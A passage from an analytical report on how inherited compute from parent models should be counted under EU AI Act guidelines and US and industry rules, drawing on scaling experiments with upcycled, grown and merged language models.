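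Liew and Kato also calculate a D* of 13 trillion tokens for stacking with a 100-billion-parameter parent, but this figure depends on how the coefficient α₃ is rounded. The coefficients they list, including α₃ = 0.003, roughly reproduce it. However, the same coefficients give a loss of 1.96 for the child of the 74-billion-token parent after 148 billion new tokens, while the measured loss was 2.19. An α₃ of about 0.0033, which also rounds to 0.003, fits that measurement and lowers D* from trillions of tokens to a few billion at most. For the 1-billion-parameter child, training from scratch already seems to do better. Their formula for models trained from scratch gives a loss of about 2.10 after 258 billion tokens, compared with 2.16 for the better of the two grown models.

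### Can this be squared with the growth experiments?

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia concluded that parents trained for longer give better grown models, but their results also show saturation. Training after growth raised the average score of the model grown at 8,000 steps by 6.4 points, but that of the model grown at 96,000 steps by only 2.3. The longer-trained parent gave a higher final score but slower improvement, as the formulas predict.

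In that test, Wang and colleagues didn't train their grown models long enough to see the advantage disappear. They used about 50 new tokens per active parameter. Liew and Kato's smallest models had lost nearly all the benefit of longer parent training by about 300 tokens per parameter, and their 1-billion-parameter models had lost half of it between about 140 and 250.

The results for a fixed total budget are harder to reconcile. Direct training beat upcycling in Liew and colleagues' calculation. But growth at least roughly matched direct training in Wang and colleagues' test, and it saved 35% of the compute in Du and colleagues' stacking experiment.

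Differences in model type probably explain much of why a two-stage budget works better for growth than for upcycling. Upcycling starts from a dense parent, which learns less per FLOP than a mixture of experts, and from identical experts with an untrained router. Wang and colleagues' grown mixtures had neither disadvantage. Model type can't explain saturation, though, because Liew and Kato also found it in dense models that kept the same size and design.

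Liew and Kato stacked parents that had mostly trained past the compute-optimal amount. Wang and colleagues found that duplicating each layer in place works better for such parents, so stacking may have made the saturation look worse. But widening, which preserves the parent's output, also showed a clear interaction (α₃ = 0.024, against 0.017 for stacking). Nobody has repeated the grid with in-place duplication.

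**Learning rate.** If a parent's learning rate has already decayed, raising it again may undo some of what the parent gained during the decay. Wang and colleagues found that additional parent training helped less once decay had begun, and they recommend growing from a checkpoint saved before then. When Liew and Kato used such checkpoints, α₃ fell from 0.017 to 0.009 for stacking but stayed at 0.004 for continued pretraining on code, so the schedule may account for part of the effect in stacking.

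The measured savings may also depend on whether the learning rate was decayed by the end of the child's run. Liew and Kato decayed it before measuring each final loss. Wang and colleagues trained their grown models at a constant rate, and Du and colleagues stopped before their decay was complete. If decay helps models trained from scratch more than grown ones, some of the reported savings would shrink. This could plausibly explain the remaining conflict, but no experiment has tested it directly.

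A more recent result supports growth when the developer plans it as part of one run. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned the training settings separately for each architecture and added layers partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the grown model to reach the same loss. A different way of connecting blocks of layers accounts for a factor of 1.25 without any growth, so growth contributes about 1.24. The combined advantage rose to 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. In this setup, early compute spent on the smaller network is worth more than the same compute spent on the full-size one. This doesn't contradict the saturation results, because the developer chooses when to stop training the small network.

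### No fixed rate of exchange

No single percentage can convert a parent's compute into reuse credit. The credit for the same parent can be positive after a short continuation and negative after a long one. Doubling the parent's training doubles its compute but may hardly change the credit. An analyst needs to know at least the method, the parent's size, and the lengths of the parent's training and the continuation. Preferably, the analyst also has a training curve for the child's design trained from random weights.

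A different formula leads to the same conclusion. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied continued pretraining of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, where the second stage uses one subject area from the original data. In their formula, the part of the loss that training can remove is mainly

A / (D₂^α₁ + c × D₁^α₂),

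with its own fitted constants. The two stages add to each other instead of multiplying, and c sets how much general training counts towards the specialised subject. Since each stage has its own exponent, the value of a parent token relative to a new one still depends on both lengths. Seto and colleagues report that Liew and Kato's formula extrapolates less well on their data. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than the form of the equation.

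None of these formulas can safely be used to calculate a frontier model's credit. Liew and colleagues' largest dense parent used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Liew and Kato's largest child about 1.6 × 10²¹. The European Union's higher threshold of 10²⁵ is thousands of times larger. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues' prediction held at eight times the largest compute budget they had fitted, but their estimate of a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP extends it roughly another 8,000-fold. Liew and Kato's formula must also fail at some point, because with enough parent training the exponent on D₂ becomes negative, which would mean that further training makes the child worse. They suggest capping the number of parent tokens that count, but they can't determine the cap from their data.

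Children of longer-trained parents improve more slowly, and this pattern is much more likely to carry over to large models than the thresholds are, because it appears in upcycling, continued pretraining and growth, including Wang and colleagues' mixtures of experts. The thresholds depend on where two nearly parallel curves cross, so an error of 0.01 or 0.02 in the loss can move them by trillions of tokens.

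## What do current rules and reporting standards count?

Regulators need a number, but no formula reliably converts a parent model's compute into reuse credit, so current rules count computation that someone has actually carried out. The rules differ mainly in whether a model's total includes the training of its parents. The most detailed ones are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

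The guidelines explain how the Commission applies two compute thresholds under the EU's AI Act. The guidelines themselves set the lower one, 10²³ FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above that figure and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and first supplies it on the EU market, must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and presumes that a model above it is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

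Both thresholds allow exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later.

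The guidelines seem unchanged since 18 July 2025. The European Commission still offered that version for download in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold. The update dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026. These dates are probably errors, but there is some chance that the Commission reissued the text that summer.

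### What goes into the total

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model.

The general rule in paragraphs 119 to 122 is that providers include in the cumulative amount all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Under paragraph 121, if a developer merges or averages existing weights, or uses them to initialise a new model, the total includes the compute used to train those weights. The Commission doesn't name upcycling or growth, but the rule covers both because they initialise a new model from existing weights.

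| Activity | Must the cumulative total include it? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
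| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Purely diagnostic evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Research that improves the model only through lessons learnt by people | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Providers can estimate total training compute from chip time or from the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The Commission gives the 6ND formula, with N as the total number of parameters, only for dense models. For a mixture of experts, a provider would instead multiply the number of training passes by the operations in one pass, which in effect uses the active parameters.

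### When a second company becomes the provider

If one company does all the work, the European Commission treats the result as a single model. The model starts with the large pretraining run, and anything the provider later does to it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Cohere's two rounds of training specialist models and merging them would both count as stages of Command A. The Commission explains in an FAQ on the Act that it chose this broad definition for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good boundary between a new version and a new model.

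A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise.

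The Commission made the test relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. An absolute limit would have allowed much less new data for large models than for small ones. The Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of this size to noticeably change the model, but the guidelines cite no experiments to support this.

A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model also counts as having it, and the modifier takes on the corresponding duties. In a separate Q&A, the European Commission describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

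*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an earlier AI Office proposal that also had a cumulative compute test. If the original model had no systemic risk, a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model once the combined compute of the original and the modification exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The final section on modifiers does not include this cumulative test.

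This leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company's compute is only 31% of the first's. Under the indicative test, the second company is therefore not the provider, and the first company released a model below the threshold. The Commission could still assess such a case individually.

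### Applying the rules to four models

The table shows how the rules apply to four examples from earlier sections, assuming in each case that the company reusing the weights didn't train the original model.

| Model | New compute (FLOP) | Share of the original's compute | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% | 8.4 × 10²², or 2.5 × 10²³ if the base counts three times | No |
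| Sakana's evolutionary merge | 4 × 10¹⁸ with the search | Not public, but tiny | Not public | No |
| Upcycled 7-billion-parameter model | 2.9 × 10²² | 35% | 1.13 × 10²³ | Just |
| Tele-FLM-1T, grown from 52 billion parameters | 2.8 × 10²³ | 44% | 9.0 × 10²³ | Yes |

For the merge of three fine-tuned models, the new compute in the table includes the fine-tuning runs. If the company had downloaded the three models instead of fine-tuning them itself, it would have contributed only the averaging, and the answer would be the same.

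The cumulative total is less clear, because paragraph 121 doesn't specify whether a shared ancestor counts once or once per parent. Counting it once fits the wording better, since the Commission asks for compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the base was pretrained only once. Otherwise, a company's own merge would include the same pretraining several times, even though the Commission regards that merge as a stage in the life of one model. But the guidelines don't state this, and the choice determines whether the merge is above 10²³ FLOP. The 30% error margin is far too small to cover a threefold difference.

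The guidelines also don't explain which parent of a merge is the "original model". Suppose a company trains its own version of the same base with another 3 × 10²² FLOP, then merges it with a second company's version, which was trained with another 4 × 10²² FLOP. The first company's new compute is 36% of the base's total but 24% of the second version's total, which is 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP. The first company would be the provider if the base is the original model, but not if the second company's version is.

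The exclusion for purely diagnostic evaluations doesn't fit Sakana's evolutionary merge, because the search used the scores to choose the merged weights. The exclusion for lessons learnt by people doesn't fit either, because an algorithm did the learning. That second exclusion fits the test runs behind Cohere's manual search better. Two searches that use the same compute could therefore count differently depending on whether a person or an algorithm interpreted the scores.

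The rule for synthetic data supports counting the whole search, including the rejected candidates. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the ten.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reaches a similar result for another kind of search. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues would count the search as training compute because it produced training examples suited to the model's current state. The study isn't the Commission's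 official position, and AlphaGo Zero's search, unlike Sakana's, led to gradient updates.

For Sakana's model, the answer has no practical effect. Mistral AI hasn't published how much text it trained its 7-billion-parameter model on. If Sakana couldn't estimate that model's training compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 8,000 times the compute Sakana used for its search.

The one-third test gives a clear answer for both merges, but not for the upcycled model. The upcycling run used 35% of the parent's compute, and a run 5% shorter would have stayed under the limit. If the compute estimates for the run and the parent were each off by the permitted 30%, in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 19% or as high as 65%.

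The result also depends on whether the developer knows or can estimate the parent's compute. If not, the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies. This run is below that limit, so the developer would not count as a provider, although the same run would make it one if the parent's compute were well documented.

A more basic question is whether the upcycled model is general-purpose at all. Its cumulative compute is above 10²³ FLOP, but the compute of its own training run is well below. Under paragraph 121, providers are to include inherited compute in the cumulative total, but for models without systemic risk the Commission uses the other definition, compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. On a narrow reading, only the new run updated this model's weights, but a broader reading also counts the parent's training, because those weights started out as the parent's.

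The Commission probably intends the broad reading. Its FAQ describes general-purpose models as those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP "of cumulative compute". An informal FAQ can't settle what the guidelines mean, but the broad reading also makes more sense. The lower threshold is supposed to indicate how versatile a model is, and a model keeps much of its versatility when someone copies its weights.

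The choice of definition also affects anyone who later modifies a child model, because the amount of training that would make them the provider is a third of the model's compute. Marco-Mini, the multilingual model that Jiang and colleagues upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B, has an own compute of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and a cumulative total of about 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is therefore about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP if only own compute counts and 5.2 × 10²² FLOP if the cumulative total counts, a sixfold difference.

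Drop-Upcycling, the method used for Marco-Mini, keeps only part of the parent's weights, but the guidelines have no rule for reducing the inherited compute in proportion. Taken literally, they require a developer who reuses only a parent's embedding table, or a few of its layers, to count all the compute used to train the parent. That seems excessive for an embedding table, but a proportional rule would have to divide the compute among weights that were all trained together.

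Marco-Mini and its parent, Qwen3-0.6B, both come from Alibaba. If the two teams count as one provider, Marco-Mini might legally be a later version of Qwen3-0.6B, although it has a different architecture and almost 30 times as many parameters. But its run of 5.1 trillion tokens might qualify as a new large pretraining run, which would make Marco-Mini a new model. This distinction can affect deadlines, because models first supplied in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's FAQ, this extra time can also cover a later release that counts as the same model.

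One project trained all three stages of the grown model Tele-FLM-1T, so in practice they would probably count as a single model with a total of 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP. If another company had taken over the 52-billion-parameter model and done both later stages, it would have added 44% to that model's training compute and become the provider.

Suppose instead that two companies had each done one stage. The first would have grown the model to 102 billion parameters using 29% of the original's compute. The second would have grown it to a trillion using about 12% of the compute behind the version it received. Neither would pass the one-third limit, so nobody would have to document the changes, even though the final model would be the same. The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of modifications by different companies. The Commission could object if one company was acting on behalf of the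 other, but developers often build on each other's open models independently.

### Copying weights and learning from outputs

A developer can also obtain a parent model's abilities through distillation, by training a new model on the parent's outputs. The EU rules then exclude the parent's training compute from the new model's total. They count the compute used to generate the outputs, but only if the resulting data isn't public.

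Take the 7-billion-parameter parent again. Upcycling it and training on 0.4 trillion tokens gives a cumulative total of 1.13 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the developer instead has the parent write 0.4 trillion tokens of private text and trains the same mixture of experts on it from random weights. Generating the text takes

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (0.4 × 10¹²) = 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and training takes 2.94 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of 3.5 × 10²². This is less than a third of the upcycled model's total and well below 10²³. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 2.94 × 10²².

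The two models wouldn't be equally good, and generating 0.4 trillion tokens with one small model may be a poor way to train another, but the example shows how the accounting differs. The 8.4 × 10²² FLOP used to train the parent count in full if the developer copies its weights, but don't count at all if the developer trains on its outputs.

The guidelines give no reason for excluding the training of distillation parents. One argument is that a developer who buys access to a model over the internet may not know how much compute was used to train it. But the makers of downloadable models often don't publish their compute either, and the Commission set fixed values to deal with this in the one-third test. A better argument is that a parent's outputs pass on only part of what it learned, while a copy of its weights passes on everything. That would justify counting less of the parent's compute,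 but not necessarily excluding all of it.

The difference matters more as developers rely less on a single pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now also depend heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which compute rules often leave out.

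Some models reuse a parent's weights and also learn from its outputs. For example, a developer might remove some of a parent's layers and then train the remainder to imitate the full model. The guidelines don't address this combination. Paragraph 121 includes the parent's training because the child keeps some of its weights, while paragraph 122 excludes it because the parent is also the teacher. Including it seems correct, since the exclusion covers the parent's role as a teacher and the reused weights are a separate reason to count its training.

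Erben, Negele and colleagues warn of the opposite problem with merges. Combining two independently trained models adds up their compute but doesn't raise capabilities in proportion, so counting every parent in full could discourage a useful technique. This is a smaller concern for ordinary averaging if a shared base counts only once.

### Industry and American definitions

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has a narrower rule for combined models. If a developer combines several independently trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum counts it as one model with all the compute of its parts. This clearly applies to Branch-Train-MiX, in which separately trained specialists become the experts of a new model. If the parts, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter, work together but have never been trained together,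 the developer reports each part's compute separately.

The brief has no rule for a merge without further training, which fits neither description. Nobody has trained the merged model as a whole, and it isn't a system of separate models because the parents no longer exist as distinct parts.

The Forum also leaves out discarded versions and branches, reasoning that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. By that reasoning, a fine-tuned model should count if it becomes part of a merge but not if a greedy soup rejects it, and the losing candidates in an evolutionary search probably shouldn't count either. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data even if the data is discarded, which suggests that rejected models should count too.

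The two texts are otherwise similar. Both count operations equally regardless of numerical precision and exclude recalculation that only saves memory. The Forum accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%, while the EU's 30% margin applies to the error in the whole estimate. When a developer makes several variants of one foundation model, the Forum suggests reporting only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

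California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This seems to include a parent model's pretraining if a developer upcycles or grows it. However, the law refers to a single original run and doesn't mention merging or distillation.

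Inherited compute matters less in California than this definition suggests, because the law's duties apply to frontier developers, which must themselves have used, or plan to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it lightly would have a frontier model but apparently wouldn't be a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test has a similar effect, but its limit depends on the parent model's training compute.

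New York's legislature took a different approach to distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, regardless of the distilled model's own FLOP total. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law, so the June 2025 wording may not match the current definition.

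Epoch AI's database is for researchers and has no legal force. It includes a base model's pretraining in the total, which would put the upcycled model at 1.13 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as under the EU's cumulative definition. The merge of three fine-tuned models is also clear under this practice, because all three share a base whose pretraining would be counted once. A model built from two independently pretrained parents would need a further rule, because it has no single base.

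## How much inherited compute should each method be credited with?

Anyone who wants a single compute figure for a model built from existing weights has four options. They can count only the model's own compute, add all of the parents' compute, add all of it except the training of openly released parents, or add only the amount that reuse saved.

The table shows the results of these options for three models, in units of the base or parent model's training compute. The first is a merge of six specialists, each trained with another 10% of the base's compute, that performs no better than the best of them. The second is the mixture of experts that Muennighoff and colleagues made from OLMo-1B and trained on 610 billion more tokens. The third is the 7-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues grew by stacking. The column on open parents assumes that the developer downloaded the base or parent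 and did all the later training.

| Model | None | All | All except open parents | Own compute plus the saving (scratch-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of six specialists | about 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | at most 1.1 |
| Upcycled OLMo-1B | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.52 | under 0.52 |
| Stacked 7-billion-parameter model | 76.6 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 120 |

### Counting none of it

A developer can measure its own compute without anyone else's records. Counting only that compute also means a hobbyist who merges two models on a laptop isn't held responsible for Meta's pretraining run. If the parent models were capable enough to concern a regulator, their makers should already have reported them.

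But checking the parents separately doesn't show what a merge can do. Sakana's best merges solved far more Japanese mathematics problems than any of their parents. A model's own compute also depends on how its developer describes the project, as it did for the model grown in three stages from 17 to 70 billion parameters.

### Counting all of it

Cumulative compute stays the same however developers divide the work. If one company stops a run after 1 trillion tokens and another resumes it from the saved checkpoint, the total is the same as for one long run. Each part of the total comes from an actual run, so an auditor can check it against records. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that developers estimate each total twice, once from chip time and once from the model's architecture. In 23 cases, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap would suggest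 an error.

For now, such audits are mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check them. Inherited compute is even harder to check because the records may belong to another company, but a hypothetical from-scratch run has no records at all.

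The main objection is that the full count is too high if the child kept little of what its parents learned. The merge in the table gets 1.6 units, but training an equally good model from scratch would take at most 1.1, the total for one specialist. The full count is therefore at least 45% too high. In general, if k parents each add a fraction x to the compute of a shared base, and the merge is no better than the best parent, the full count is too high by a factor of at least

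(1 + kx) / (1 + x).

If eight parents each added 1% to the compute of a shared base, the factor is only 1.07, provided the base is counted once, as Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend. Two independently pretrained parents of equal compute would give a factor of 2, but ordinary averaging rarely works on such parents.

The error is larger for the upcycled model. Its full count is 1.52 units, about three times the compute needed to train an equally good mixture from scratch, so all of the parent's compute is excess. The error shrinks if the developer keeps training the child. After 2 trillion new tokens, the child's own compute would be about 1.7 units and its full count 2.7, roughly 1.6 times the right figure.

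For the stacked model, the full count is too low, at 77.6 units against 120.

In these examples, the full count is wrong by a factor of about three or less, while counting no inherited compute makes the merge's figure too low by a factor of around a trillion. The full count is far too high only if a child takes very little from a very large parent. Suppose a developer copies only the embedding table of Llama-3.1-8B into a small model and trains it with 10²¹ FLOP. The full count would be about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 700 times the compute used in the new training. A regulator could handle such cases as the EU handles models above 10²⁵ FLOP, by letting the provider argue that the model is less capable than its full count suggests.

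### Exempting openly released parents

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that goes into developing the finished system, including compute used by purchased services and formal partners. Their total can exceed cumulative compute because it includes discarded branches. If a developer fine-tunes 72 models for a greedy soup and uses only a few of them, all 72 count. Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that the developer obtained for free and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

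They suggest one exception to the open exemption, under which regulators could still count a resource that the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before work on the new model began. Without this exception, a developer could exempt its own base model by publishing it first. The cut-off can change a model's total about sixfold. Marco-Mini and its parent both come from Alibaba, so Marco-Mini's total would be about 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP if work on it began within six months of the parent's release, but 2.6 × 10²² if it began later.

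Casper and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. The first, a practical one, is that records of where open models and data come from are often inconsistent. That is true, but most inherited compute usually comes from one large pretraining run, which outsiders can often estimate. The European Commission did this for eight widely used models, using parameter and token counts for six and GPU-hours for two. One of the eight has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same figures as Marco-Mini's parent. A developer may not know the origin of all its data, and the Commission exempts public synthetic data because it can be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to weights, because a developer knows which ones it loaded.

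The second reason is that open resources provide a "zero-effort capability floor". Anyone can download the parent, so its abilities are available even if nobody modifies it. This is a good reason not to burden a company that releases a nearly identical copy, but a weaker reason to leave the parent's compute out of the modified model's total, because that model has the same abilities and further training can add to them.

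Casper and colleagues acknowledge that modest further development can substantially change a highly capable model. They mention one possible remedy, from a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but make no recommendation. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Each threshold was paired with a minimum cost.

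The EU has no exemption for open weights, but it doesn't make everyone who uses them responsible for them. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 5 × 10²⁴. With the open exemption, the total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Under the EU's cumulative rule, it is 2.5 × 10²⁵. But the company added only 25% to the original's compute, which is below the one-third limit, so it normally wouldn't become the provider. The EU uses total compute to judge what the model might be able to do and the share added to decide who is responsible for it, which seems better than an exemption that changes both answers.

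### Counting only what reuse saved

In theory, the saving is the best quantity to add for predicting capability, because the model's own compute plus the saving is the compute a fresh run would need to match it. But measuring the saving requires the fresh run that reuse was meant to avoid, and whoever picks the test and tunes the comparison has a lot of control over the figure. For a child trained past the crossover, the total would also be lower than the compute the developer actually used.

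As a shortcut for grown models, Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold by an estimated saving of 20 to 76%. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would then fall to between 2.4 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This can count the parent twice, depending on how the saving was measured. Lowering a threshold by a fraction s has the same effect as dividing the model's compute by 1 − s. Take BERT-Base, grown with LiGO, and let training it from scratch cost 100 units. The child's own compute was 55.3 units, so the saving without the parent was 44.7%, and the parent took roughly 22 units. Adjusting own compute gives the right answer, and adjusting cumulative compute doesn't:

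55.3 / (1 − 0.447) = 100,

(55.3 + 22) / (1 − 0.447) ≈ 140.

The second calculation counts the parent twice, as training that took place and as training that the child avoided. A regulator that uses cumulative compute, as the EU does, needs the saving calculated with the parent's compute included. That saving is about 22% here, which brings the result back to about 100.

The 20 to 76% range combines both kinds of saving because it includes results from staged training and LiGO. The 76% figure comes from an image classifier, and the same growth method saved only 39.2% on BERT-Base.

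Double counting makes little difference for the stacked model because its parent took little compute. It matters much more when a developer enlarges a model that has already trained for a long time. Suppose someone grows Llama-3.1-8B to 11.5 billion parameters and trains it on another 300 billion tokens. The larger model's own compute is 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, and its parent took about 7.2 × 10²³. Adjusting for a 76% saving gives 8.6 × 10²² FLOP when applied to own compute and 3.1 × 10²⁴ when applied to cumulative compute. If the larger model is only slightly better than its parent, the first figure is much too low and the second much too high.

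The adjustment also treats growth differently from other efficient training methods. Mixtures of experts, for example, learn more per FLOP than dense models, yet the EU applies the same threshold to both. An unadjusted cumulative total is therefore the better rule for grown models, even though it is sometimes too low.

### Which measure suits which purpose?

Cumulative compute, with each shared run counted once, is the best of the four options for screening, but it barely distinguishes between members of one model family. Every descendant of the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's list starts above 10²³ FLOP, including a merge that took a few minutes. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of individual models.

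A regulator would then need another way to notice that one member of a family has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct method, which compares the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, and an indirect method, which uses signs such as the compute and data that went into the modification. Only the direct method is useful for merges, because merging takes almost no compute and no new data.

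Researchers who compare methods should report the compute saved both with and without counting the parent model's training, because a method can save compute for someone who already has the smaller model and waste it for someone who doesn't. Scratch-equivalent compute is practical here because small models take little enough compute that researchers can train them from random weights and publish the whole training curve.

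Energy accounts should use own compute, because it can be added up across models without double counting. The base model, three fine-tuned versions and merge described earlier used about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP in total. Adding their five cumulative totals would give 4.2 × 10²³, five times the correct figure. An energy account should also include failed runs and searches, preferably from measured electricity use, because a FLOP count understates how long a search occupies chips. A company that wants the footprint of a single model has to assign it a share of the base's training and state how many descendants it assumed. The EU is unlikely to set a standard soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission has made energy reporting a low priority.

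The open exemption makes sense for assigning responsibility, which should depend on what a company did itself. Casper and colleagues' total covers a company's own training, its purchases and its partners' work, all of which it can document. The EU's one-third test has a similar aim, but it uses compute only as an indicator. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the test is really about whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. A merged model with new and dangerous abilities could therefore make its developer a provider, even though the merge itself used almost no compute.

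### Should compute only trigger an evaluation?

If compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argue, evaluations then determine what the developer has to do. This view favours the full count, because too high a total leads to an unnecessary evaluation, while too low a total may leave a capable model untested.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker is more critical of thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore what a model gains from extra computation when people use it. Reused models also support her argument, since the two merges compared in *EvoGM* had the same parents but very different skills. Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for preselecting models but are not enough on their own.

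Recent data support keeping the filter. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models with more training compute scored higher when using the same number of tokens to answer. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,000. Extra tokens also helped less and less. The analysis covers models in general, so it supports using training compute but not any particular way of counting a parent model's compute.

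Some researchers want compute thresholds to trigger more than tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that evaluations can't find failures nobody has thought to test for, and proposes using compute thresholds to pause development. The concern is reasonable, but stricter consequences require more accurate counting. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². Under such a rule, a threefold overcount could get an upcycled model banned, rather than just tested unnecessarily. The institute also proposes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, so its rules wouldn't rely on a single total.

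Under EU law, passing 10²⁵ FLOP is normally enough to bring extra duties, so compute already does more than trigger an evaluation. But evaluation has become more important in 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

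The threshold itself may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, despite calls from experts and governments. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's priorities for 2026 include reviewing the threshold. The Commission can also amend its guidelines without changing the Act, so it could separately settle how to count a shared base.

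Benchmarks could eventually help filter models. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many tests into a few measures of general capability to identify the most advanced models. This would suit merged models well as long as the developer didn't use the same tests to search for the merge, because the result doesn't depend on the models' ancestry.

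### What developers should report

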